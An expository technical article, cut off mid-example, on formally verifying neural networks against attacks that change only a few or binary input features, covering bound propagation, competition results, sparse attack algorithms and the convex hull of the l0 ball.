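# Verifying neural networks against binary and discrete input changes (l0 perturbations)

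## Discrete changes to an input, and how a verifier reasons about a network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a malware detector, which should still detect a malicious program after a minor change to the program's binary.

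Most verifiers define a small change to an input as one in which every feature (every pixel, say) may change slightly. But some attackers change only a few features, by any amount, and some features cannot change slightly at all, such as a flag in a malware report that is either 0 or 1. These discrete perturbations are poorly represented by the convex regions over which most verification methods compute.

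### Which features, or which values

A change to an input can be discrete in which features change or in the values they take. In a few-pixel attack, the choice of features is discrete. The attacker picks at most t pixels out of, for example, 784 and can set each to any shade between black and white, so the set of possible images is infinite. In other cases the values are discrete, as when a bit flips, a synonym replaces a word, or a graph gains or loses an edge. Often both are discrete, as when a malware author can switch at most t flags out of a thousand, and the set of possible inputs is then finite.

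The second kind can be treated like the first. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, note that word replacement resembles a few-pixel attack if each word has its own embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. A replaced word may then take any value in the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original word and its substitutes. The drawback is that the box also contains vectors that belong to no word.

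The number t is the attacker's budget. Write x for the original input and D for the set of valid inputs. The l0 ball of radius t around x is then

B(x, t) = { y in D : y differs from x in at most t features }.

For images, D is a box that gives each pixel its range. A colour pixel counts as one feature with three channels, so changing all three counts as one change. For k binary features, D is the set of all strings of k bits. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so the l0 ball holds every string within Hamming distance t of the original. It has 1 + k + (k choose 2) + … + (k choose t) members, or about 167 million for a thousand features and t = 3. When pixels vary over continuous ranges, the members of the ball can't be counted this way, but the ball is a union of (k choose t) flat pieces, one for each choice of t pixels. In *FOCUSBRANCH*,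 Deng, He and colleagues (2026) give about 2.4 trillion choices for a 28 × 28 image and t = 5.

A network is locally robust at x for budget t if it gives every input in the l0 ball the same label as x. Verifiers usually check this using the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the score of a rival label. If the smallest margin over the ball is above zero for every rival, the network is robust at x.

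The name l0 comes from a family of ways to measure a change. The l∞ size is the largest change to any single feature, the l1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length. The l0 size counts the changed features and ignores how far each one moved. On a grey image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the measures come apart like this:

| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
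|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five pixels go from 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Every pixel rises by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

For binary features, l0 and l1 are equal, and every change has l∞ size 1 however many bits it flips, so a limit on l∞ either forbids all flips or permits all of them. The l∞, l1 and l2 balls are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside. The l0 ball is not convex. With t = 1, it contains a copy of the image with only the first pixel changed and another with only the second changed, but their average differs from the original in both pixels and so lies outside the ball.

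### Bounding a small network by hand

A network alternates affine steps, which multiply by weights and add constants, with activation functions. The commonest activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the margin m as its output:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

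a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2)

m = a1 − a2 + 0.75

Let the original input be (1, 1), where m is 2.75. When both inputs range freely over the box, m stays positive, since its smallest value is 0.75. A verifier has to prove this without trying every point.

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of any way to attempt verification. It carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time.

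| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0 | 2 |
| z2 | −1 | 1 |
| a1 | 0 | 2 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 |
| m | −0.25 | 2.75 |

The lower bound on m is −0.25, which is negative, so the proof fails. This bound combines a1 = 0, which requires the input (0, 0), with a2 = 1, which requires the input (1, 0). No single input produces both, but separate intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs.

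Linear bound propagation retains that dependence. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input and leaves the numbers until last. Affine steps cause no loss here, and neither does a ReLU whose argument never changes sign: z1 is never negative, so a1 = x1 + x2 exactly. The second neuron is harder, because z2 can be negative or positive. For a z that ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph of max(0, z) is a bent line, and the ReLU relaxation encloses it between straight ones. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

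max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Below the graph any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do, and stronger tools tune α to get the best final bound. With l = −1 and u = 1 the upper line gives a2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.5. Since a2 enters the margin with a minus sign, this is the line that matters:

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.25.

The last step is to minimize a linear function over the input region. This is easy over a box, because the verifier can set each input separately to whichever end of its range lowers the function. Here it sets both inputs to 0 and the minimum is 0.25, so the proof succeeds, even though this bound is 0.5 below the true value. In a deeper network, the verifier works layer by layer. It substitutes the relaxations backwards until only the inputs remain, optimizes over the region, and uses the resulting bounds l and u to relax the next layer of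 ReLUs.

The verifier uses the input region only when optimizing a linear function over it, but the choice of region can decide whether the proof succeeds. Reducing the constant in m from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the linear bound to 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25. Its minimum over the box is −0.25, and the proof fails. That minimum is at (0, 0), which changes both features of the original input (1, 1), so an attacker with a budget of t = 1 cannot reach it. Among the inputs this attacker can reach, the bound is smallest at (1, 0), where it equals 0.25, and the proof succeeds. With many features, the verifier finds the same kind of minimum by adding up the t largest contributions of single features, a rule called the top-t bound.

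Boxes and linear bounds are examples of abstract domains, the families of shapes that verifiers use to enclose the values a network can take. A zonotope writes every neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms between −1 and 1. In the example, z1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 and z2 = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2, which preserves the fact that both depend on the same inputs. Polyhedra keep linear inequalities between neurons, which is more precise but takes more computation. A star set is the image, under an affine map, of a region defined by linear constraints. By splitting at each ReLU, a tool can represent the outputs of a ReLU network exactly, as a union of stars. Each single shape in these families is convex.

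### What a verdict guarantees

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. Interval and linear bounds are both sound, because their only error is to enlarge the set of possible outputs. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the stated set is robust. Neither method is complete on its own. With the constant at 0.25, the linear bound over the box was −0.25 although the true minimum is 0.25, and in such a case an incomplete verifier can only return "unknown". Albarghouthi's textbook divides the field in the same way, into constraint-based methods, which are complete and encode the network and the property as one system of constraints for a solver, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate.

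Branch and bound closes much of the gap between them. The verifier splits an undecided problem into cases that together cover it, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is still too weak. In the example, one split on the sign of z2 is enough. If z2 ≥ 0, then a2 = z2 and m = 2·x2 + 0.25. If z2 ≤ 0, then a2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2 + 0.25. In both cases m is at least 0.25, so the network is robust over the entire box. The splitting must end because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, but n neurons of uncertain sign can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. A verifier can also branch on the input, for instance by halving a box or, as Deng and colleagues do, by grouping perturbations by which pixels they change.

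Results from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, give an idea of how much splitting helps. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on both the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU, and a deliberately simple baseline called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. On the 3,373 instances of the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several benchmarks had already removed instances that plain linear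 bounds can settle. Still, the results suggest that simple methods find most of the counterexamples and that branch and bound helps mainly with proofs.

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Other tools do not claim to be sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and optimizes around the extremes, and its developer describes its claims of robustness as high-confidence but unsound.

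### The questions that current tools receive

VNN-COMP also shows which input regions the field works with. Each instance pairs a network in the ONNX file format with a query written in VNN-LIB, a language for describing counterexamples as conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The tool returns "unsat" if no input meets the conditions, which means the property holds, or "sat" together with an input that meets them. The input conditions are alternatives, each a conjunction of constraints, and in practice they nearly always describe a box or a list of boxes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for that year's 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks.

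*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a successor with a formal grammar, type annotations and queries over several networks at once, and the 2026 entrants widely adopted it. Support for discrete inputs has not followed. According to the documentation of Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, the language excludes networks with Boolean inputs because verifiers and training methods don't support them.

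None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an l0 ball as its input region, though three come close. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logical formulas into networks, so its inputs should be 0 or 1. But the query allows each input to take any value from 0 to 1, and half of the network is there to reject non-binary values through a second output that is positive unless every input is 0 or 1. (Two ReLUs per variable can compute this output, since max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between.) The network encodes the binary constraint, and the input region given to the tool is still a box.

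In safeNLP, the changes begin as edits to characters, words and whole sentences. A language model embeds the edited sentences, and the tools receive the smallest box around the resulting points in a 30-dimensional space. Some VGGNet16 queries perturb a single pixel of a photograph, but a random seed picks the pixel beforehand. A proof for that pixel does not cover the others, whereas a few-pixel attacker chooses after looking at all of them. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with binary weights and activations, but its perturbations are ordinary l∞ boxes around an image. MalBeWare, a malware classifier with about 4,000 inputs, might come closer to testing discrete input changes, but the organizers list it without a description.

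The query format could in principle express a few-pixel ball exactly, as a list of alternative boxes, one for each choice of t pixels. For a 28 × 28 image, the list would have 784 boxes at t = 1, which a tool could work through, but 2.4 trillion at t = 5.

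## Attacks that change only a few features

An attacker has as many choices of pixels as a verifier but needs only one that works. An l0-bounded attack searches the ball B(x, t) for an input with a negative margin, meaning that the network scores a wrong label above the correct one. Some attacks fix t and either succeed or fail, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest number of changes that causes a misclassification. White-box attacks compute gradients from the network's weights, whereas black-box attacks only submit inputs and read the scores.

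As Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, point out, finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard, so practical attacks rely on heuristics.

### Why the gradient is not enough

The standard attack for l∞ budgets is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss depends on each feature, moves every feature slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and returns to the nearest permitted input if it has left the permitted region. This method has two problems with an l0 budget.

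One difficulty is that the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.01 leaves the count as it was, and the count drops only when the change is exactly zero. Its derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent can't use it to choose which pixels to restore. An attack can instead leave the count out of its objective and enforce a budget of t pixels by projection, keeping the t largest changes after each step and resetting the others to zero. PGD0, a 2019 attack, works this way, but Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that it tends to get stuck in local optima. Because pixels outside the current set are reset after every step, one can enter only if a single step makes its change larger than one already in the set.

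The other problem is the size of each change. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a few-pixel attacker can turn black into white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error. For a pixel with C colour channels, let λ be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. The effect on the margin that the gradient predicts can then differ from the true effect by as much as λC/2. (ReLU networks meet the smoothness condition only piecewise, so the bound explains the error better than it predicts it.)

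In partly finished attacks on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images) and ImageNet (here, 224 × 224 photographs), the gradient poorly predicted the effect of changing one more pixel. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist l∞ or l2 attacks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. For two of the ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

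### Greedy, random and smooth search

The oldest way around these problems is a greedy search, which changes the most influential feature, then the next, until the label changes or the budget runs out. The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues (2016) ranked features by the derivatives of the network's outputs, but attacks that can revise their choice of pixels have since replaced it. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a recent greedy attack, orders pixels by the gradient of a surrogate network, then tests changes to one pixel at a time on the target network and keeps those that lower the loss.

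Greedy choice fails when features matter only together. For example, if the margin is m = 1 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and the original input is (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves m at 1 and the gradient is zero, but changing both lowers m to −1. GreedyPixel also never revises its pixel order. In the 2026 comparison, which limited it to the first 20 pixels in that order, it failed on 48% to 69% of images on the nine CIFAR-10 networks.

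Random search needs no gradient. The one-pixel attack (2017) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for pixels to change. Simpler random searches such as Sparse-RS (2022) replaced it, and evaluators now run Sparse-RS alongside gradient-based attacks. Sparse-RS starts with t random pixels, swaps some of them for others, gives each new pixel a random colour with every channel at either 0 or 1, and keeps the result only if the loss improves.

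That last condition makes a large difference. Suppose changing any of 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attacker can change 20 pixels, of which at least 10 must be among those 50. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every new set of pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts its chance of success at no more than about one in 70 million per step. If the attack instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average.

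The remaining option is to replace the yes-or-no choice of pixels with something continuous. SparseFool (2019) approximated the network's decision boundary by a flat surface and looked for a way to cross it by changing few values. Attacks that use a smooth approximation of the choice of pixels, or of the number of changes, have replaced it. On one CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues found that SparseFool succeeded on 19% of images when changing at most 24 colour values, while their own attack succeeded on 77%.

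Sparse-PGD, the attack of Zhong and Liu, splits the change into colours and a mask that marks which pixels change. The colours only have to stay within their range, so the attack updates them with ordinary gradient steps. For the mask, it keeps a real-valued score for each pixel, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and selects the t pixels with the highest scores. Small changes in the scores usually don't alter the selection, so the attack draws new random scores if the selection stays the same for three rounds. One version updates only the colours of the selected pixels, while a second explores more widely by updating all colours, weighted by their scores.

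### σ-zero, step by step

σ-zero is a white-box, minimum-norm attack that replaces the count with a smooth function. If δi is the change to feature i, the function is

s(δ) = Σ δi² / (δi² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47, and a change of 0.003 contributes 0.009. The function is close to the true count for large changes and slopes towards zero for small ones.

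For d features, the attack minimizes

max(0, m) + (1 if the label is still correct, otherwise 0) + s(δ)/d,

where m is the margin over the strongest rival label. The last term is always below 1, so every input that fools the network has a lower objective than every input that doesn't. Once the network is fooled, the first two terms are flat and only the smooth count remains to be reduced. If that pushes the input back across the boundary, the margin comes into play again. This removes the need for a weight between the two aims. By contrast, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has one weight for sparsity and another for a penalty that keeps the changes faint.

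The procedure starts from no change at all, a step size of 1 and a threshold of 0.3. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest entry in absolute value.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip every feature to its valid range.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than the threshold.
4. Reduce the step size. Raise the threshold slightly if the network is fooled, and lower it if not.
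5. Store the input if it fools the network with fewer changes than any before.

In the first round, the third step keeps only features whose gradient is at least 0.3 times the largest. Later rounds keep more features while the attack is failing and fewer once it succeeds.

The third step, the threshold, is essential. On the most resistant network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. With the smooth count but without the threshold, the median was 3,070, because the attack spread tiny changes over almost the whole image. Leaving out only the division in the first step raised the median to 65, while using a fixed threshold made hardly any difference.

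Cinà and colleagues allowed the attack 1,000 rounds per image. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other kinds of attack, the median number of colour values it had to change ranged from 11 to 32. The range was 16 to 34 for its closest competitor, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves back towards the original. On four ImageNet networks, the medians were 3 to 23 of 150,528 values for the attack and 4 to 31 for the competitor. The attack was also much faster on these networks, taking 1 to 6 seconds per image, while the competitor took about 180 to 230.

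These medians include images that the network misclassified before any attack, which count as successes with zero changes. The ImageNet network with a median of 3 has a listed accuracy of 62.6%, so more than a third of its images probably fall into this group, and the median for images it classifies correctly must be higher.

### Stronger attacks since then

Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble described by Zhong and Liu, runs Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes a newer attack, GRS, designed to match the ensemble's strength in a single run. Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, but it uses the gradient to guide each proposal. It is more likely to add pixels with a high predicted effect and to remove pixels that contribute little, and it sets each new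 pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient. It avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

The sign is more reliable than the size. A pixel with three channels has eight extreme colours. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the colour chosen by sign was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accepting only improvements had by far the largest effect on the result. When GRS accepted every proposal, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

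The table gives robust accuracy, the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The value t is measured in pixels.

| Network and budget | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training, t = 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
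| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks, t = 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks, t = 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, t = 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 78.4% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, t = 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Over 18 such settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight and significantly weaker on one, the l2 network in the table. On CIFAR-10 it ran about four to five times faster than the three ensemble members together. Independent tests would be useful because the comparison comes from the paper that introduces GRS, though its developers did the tuning on separate images. The finding that Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS fail on different networks doesn't depend on GRS.

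### Counting pixels and counting colour values

σ-zero looks poor in that table, although Cinà and colleagues found it stronger than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in almost all of their tests. Much of the difference could come from what each side counts. σ-zero minimizes the number of single colour values, while the table counts whole pixels. A budget of 20 pixels permits 60 colour values, three for each pixel. If σ-zero fools the network by changing one channel in each of 30 pixels, it has used half as many values as the budget permits, but the table records a failure because it has touched too many pixels. The two comparisons also differ in networks and running time, so they don't settle which attack is stronger.

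The few-pixel verifiers of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen and of Deng and colleagues also count whole pixels rather than single colour values. Changing t colour values touches at most t pixels, so a proof of robustness for t pixels also covers every change to t values. An attack that changes t pixels, however, may change up to 3t values, so results carry over only in part. σ-zero's median of 11 values on a CIFAR-10 network thus corresponds to between 4 and 11 pixels, depending on how the values are spread.

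The same l0 budget can appear as two different numbers, depending on whether a paper counts pixels or the colour values within them. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists a budget of 360 for CIFAR-10 and notes in a footnote that this is 120 pixels. The two counts are equal for grey images, which have one value per pixel. σ-zero's medians of 16 and 9 for two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, are therefore also numbers of pixels.

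### Binary features, words and edges

When features are binary, like the flags in a malware report, each has only one other value, so the attacker only chooses which ones to flip. The gradient can still be used to rank flips, since the predicted effect of each is the derivative times +1 or −1. But a flip changes the feature across its whole range, so the prediction can be as wrong as it is for pixels. Searches that swap features and keep improvements carry over directly. σ-zero does not, because it can leave a flag at 0.4, which describes no program, and rounding the flag to 0 or 1 may undo the attack. A malware author also has to keep the program working, which rules out some flips and requires others to be made together.

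An attacker who replaces words in a text chooses which positions to change and picks each new word from a short list. In a sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, a budget of t = 3 gives about 1.16 million sentences. A greedy attacker would try the 200 single replacements, keep the best, and continue from there, using fewer than 600 trials in total. Gradients can shorten the list by predicting how the score changes when one word's vector replaces another's. Moving a vector gradually leads to points that belong to no word, which is a problem for both the attacker and the verifier.

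In a graph, the features are the pairs of nodes, each of which either has an edge or doesn't. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs, so even t = 2 allows about 125 billion combinations. An undirected edge occupies two entries in the matrix that represents the graph, so a tool that counts entries reports twice as many changes as one that counts edges.

### What success and failure prove

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at the original input for some budget. Anyone can check this by running the network on the altered input, seeing the wrong label and counting the changed features, without trusting the attack's code. If s features changed, the network is not robust at that input for any budget of s or more. Its robust budget, the largest t for which it is robust there, is therefore at most s − 1. A verifier's proof gives a lower bound on the robust budget, and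 if the two bounds are equal, the robust budget is known exactly.

A failed attack gives no bound. On the network in the table that was trained against Sparse-PGD, 75% of images survived that attack with a budget of 20 pixels. Sparse-RS, which ignores gradients, cut this to 35.2%. The gradient's ranking of pixels is misleading on this network, since its correlation with their true effects is −0.24. The ensemble and GRS together left 31.9%, less than either alone, so even the strongest attacks each missed images that the other could break.

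More computing time does not always help, because some attacks never try certain inputs. Sparse-RS and GRS change pixels only to extreme colours. Suppose a pixel x starts at 0 and the network's margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.1, which two ReLUs can compute. The margin is 0.4 at black and white but −0.1 at medium grey, where the network makes an error. Neither attack would find this error, however long it ran.

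Trying inputs can verify a network only when the features take discrete values, because the l0 ball is then finite and an attacker can test every input in it. For a thousand binary flags, this takes 1,001 runs of the network if at most one flag can change (t = 1), and about 8.3 trillion if up to five can change (t = 5).

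## Why a continuous input region overstates a discrete change

When an attacker can change only a few features, the inputs they can reach form a set with gaps. A verifier that works with convex regions has to include the inputs in those gaps too, and the network may make mistakes on them. How many inputs this adds depends on the shape of the region. With a box, verification usually fails when the attacker can change just one feature (t = 1). The smallest convex region containing the reachable inputs is far tighter than the box, but it still includes inputs that the attacker can't produce.

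### Trillions of flat boxes, or one enormous one

The l0 ball of an image is a union of boxes, in each of which t chosen pixels range freely and the others stay fixed. For a greyscale image with three pixels and t = 2, the ball consists of three squares that all meet at the original image.

An ordinary verifier can take any one of these boxes as its input region without enlarging it, but there are too many of them. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) report in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* that a 28 × 28 image has 16 billion boxes for t = 4 and 320 trillion for t = 6. They consider it infeasible to check the boxes one at a time beyond t = 2. Even at one millisecond per box, checking them all would take six months for t = 4 and 77 years for the 2.4 trillion boxes at t = 5.

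Drawing one box around the whole l0 ball is a simple shortcut, but the smallest such box is the entire input space D. For every pixel, the ball contains an image where that pixel is black and another where it is white, so the box must give every pixel its full range. This holds for every image and every budget t ≥ 1.

To prove robustness over this box, a verifier would have to show that the network gives every possible image the same label. As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out, this is false for any network that assigns more than one label. A more precise verifier would not help. If the original image is a 7, a complete verifier can correctly report that the box contains an image the network labels 3, but that image may differ from the original in hundreds of pixels. Shrinking the box would not help either, because a smaller box would leave out some one-pixel attacks, making the proof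 unsound.

The same happens with binary features. For 1,000 of them, the bounding box is [0, 1]^1000. It has 2^1000 corners, each a valid string of bits, but an attacker who can flip at most one bit (t = 1) can reach only 1,001 of them.

Boxes work much better when the attacker can change only a small, known group of features. If only 20 known pixels can change, the bounding box has 20 dimensions, and the network may well give every point in it the same label.

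### Limiting the total change

A box limits each feature separately. An l1 ball limits the total size of all the changes, which is closer to a budget. If every feature ranges from −1 to 1 and starts at 0, no single change can exceed 1. So t changes add up to at most t, and the l1 ball of radius t contains the whole l0 ball. For 784 features and t = 5, the volume of the l1 ball is less than one part in 10^1382 of the volume of the box.

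The l1 ball allows single features to change too much. At its corners, one feature takes up the entire budget, so at t = 5, a feature whose valid values end at 1 can reach 5. If the features are pixels, this is far brighter than white, and a network may misclassify such an input without being vulnerable to a real attack.

Two simple linear functions show how the errors differ. The table gives their smallest values for 784 features and t = 5.

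| Region | Smallest value of one feature | Smallest sum of all features |
|---|---|---|
| l0 ball | −1 | −5 |
| Bounding box | −1 | −784 |
| l1 ball of radius 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Box and l1 ball combined | −1 | −5 |

The box bounds a single feature exactly, but its bound on the sum is too loose to be useful. The l1 ball is exact for the sum, but its bound on a single feature is five times too large. Imposing both limits gives exact bounds in both cases, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that, with a suitable scaling, this holds for every linear function.

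### The convex hull of the l0 ball

The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its members. Any convex region that contains the l0 ball also contains the ball's hull, so the hull is the smallest single convex region that a sound verifier can use.

When every feature starts in the middle of a range from −1 to 1, the hull is the box intersected with the l1 ball of radius t. For other starting points, the l1 limit needs a correction. For example, if every pixel in an image is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, each can move by at most 0.5. An l1 limit of 5 would then allow ten pixels to turn fully black or white, twice as many as a budget of t = 5 permits.

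Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore measure each change as a fraction of the room available in that direction. If feature i starts at xi and ranges from ai to bi, its scaled distance is

di(y) = (yi − xi) / (bi − xi) if yi is above xi,

di(y) = (xi − yi) / (xi − ai) if yi is below xi,

and zero if yi equals xi. In a range from −1 to 1, moving from 0 to 0.3 has a scaled distance of 0.3. Moving from 0.7 down to the same value has a scaled distance of only 0.4/1.7, or about 0.24, because there is more room below 0.7. A feature that starts at the end of its range has no room beyond it, and the distance in that direction is infinite.

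With k features, the theorem says that the convex hull of B(x, t) is

{ y in D : d1(y) + d2(y) + … + dk(y) ≤ t }.

The sum condition alone defines a polytope that resembles an l1 ball, stretched by different amounts above and below each feature's starting value. The hull is the part of this polytope inside the box.

One half of the proof is to show that the region contains the convex hull of the l0 ball. Every input in the ball has at most t changed features, each with a scaled distance of at most 1, so it satisfies the condition. The region is also convex, because each scaled distance is a V-shaped function of its feature, and a convex region that contains the ball must contain its hull.

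The other half of the proof shows that the region contains no points outside the convex hull of the l0 ball. A bounded, closed convex region is the convex hull of its extreme points, the points that do not lie midway between two other points of the region, so it is enough to show that every extreme point belongs to the l0 ball.

At an extreme point of the region, every feature is either at its starting value or at an end of its range. Suppose instead that one feature lies strictly between its starting value and an end, so that its scaled distance is a fraction such as 0.4. If the distances add up to less than t, that feature can move slightly in either direction without leaving the region, so the point is midway between two others in the region and is not extreme. If the distances add up to exactly t, a second feature must also have a fractional distance, because t is a whole number. Moving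 one of these features slightly outwards and the other inwards by the same scaled distance keeps the sum at t, as does the reverse, so the point is again a midpoint. Each changed feature of an extreme point therefore contributes 1 to the sum, so at most t features have changed.

The argument depends on t being a whole number. If t were 1.5, one full change plus half of another would be an extreme point, which an attacker limited to one change could not reach.

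The hull of a five-pixel attack contains images with ten pixels each moved halfway to black or white, since such an image is the average of two attacks on five pixels each. It also contains images in which all 784 pixels have moved 0.64% of the way to black or white, because it limits the sum of these fractions rather than the number of changed pixels.

For colour images, a pixel's scaled distance is the largest scaled distance among its channels. If the red channel has moved 0.9 of the way to its limit and the green channel 0.2, the pixel contributes 0.9. Taking the largest matches the attacker's budget, which counts pixels rather than channels.

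### Small volume, distant corners

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also calculate how much space these regions take up. The scaled polytope, including the parts outside the box, has volume

vol(D) · t^k / k!

and the hull has volume

vol(D) · (t^k / k!) · Σ (−1)^r · (k choose r) · (1 − r/t)^k, summed over r = 0, …, t − 1.

The second formula comes from probability theory. After rescaling, the hull's share of the box is the probability that k random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, sum to at most t. For 784 numbers the expected sum is 392, so a sum of 5 or less is almost impossible. Neither volume depends on the original image.

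For three features and t = 2, the polytope has 4/3 of the volume of the box and the hull has 5/6. With 20 features, each has about four ten-trillionths of the box's volume, and the polytope is only 0.002% larger than the hull. By volume alone, leaving out the box would then make hardly any difference.

The table of minima shows why comparing volumes is misleading. A linear function over a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, even though the corners of this polytope are thin spikes with almost no volume. In the paper's tests with attacks confined to smaller groups of pixels, verification over the polytope did worse than over the box once t exceeded 4, although the box has a far larger volume when the group is large.

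Volume also can't measure how far the hull overstates the attack, because the l0 ball consists of flat pieces and has zero volume whenever t is smaller than k.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so the extra points in the hull don't change that minimum. The top-t bound is therefore exact for both the l0 ball and its hull, and a verifier that uses it never has to construct the hull.

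### The hull for binary features

The theorem assumes that each feature ranges over an interval, but it also gives the hull for bits. Allow each bit, for the moment, to take any value from 0 to 1. Every starting value is at one end of this range, so all the room is on the other side and amounts to exactly 1. The scaled distance is then the ordinary distance, and the hull becomes

{ y in [0, 1]^k : |y1 − x1| + … + |yk − xk| ≤ t }.

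By the argument above, every feature of an extreme point is at its starting value or at an end of its range. Here those values are all 0 or 1, so the extreme points are binary strings within Hamming distance t of the starting input. These strings all belong to the discrete l0 ball, so the region is also the convex hull of that ball.

The absolute values disappear when the original input is known. A bit that starts at 0 contributes yi, and a bit that starts at 1 contributes 1 − yi. For the original string 101 and t = 1, the condition is

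(1 − y1) + y2 + (1 − y3) ≤ 1, or y1 − y2 + y3 ≥ 1.

Of the eight three-bit strings, only the original (101) and its three single-bit flips (001, 111 and 100) satisfy the inequality. This one linear inequality, together with the range of each bit, therefore expresses the whole budget.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) already used this kind of region to verify networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Each node has binary features, such as the words that occur in a document. The attacker can flip a limited number of features in total across the node and its neighbourhood, and a limited number at each node. The relaxation lets every feature take any value from 0 to 1 and replaces both limits on the number of flips with limits on the l1 size of the change. When only the total limit applies, the relaxed region is exactly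 the hull above.

### Errors between the bits

Even this hull can be too large, and a network with a single bit as its input is enough to show it. Let the margin be

g(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.25 = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) − 0.25.

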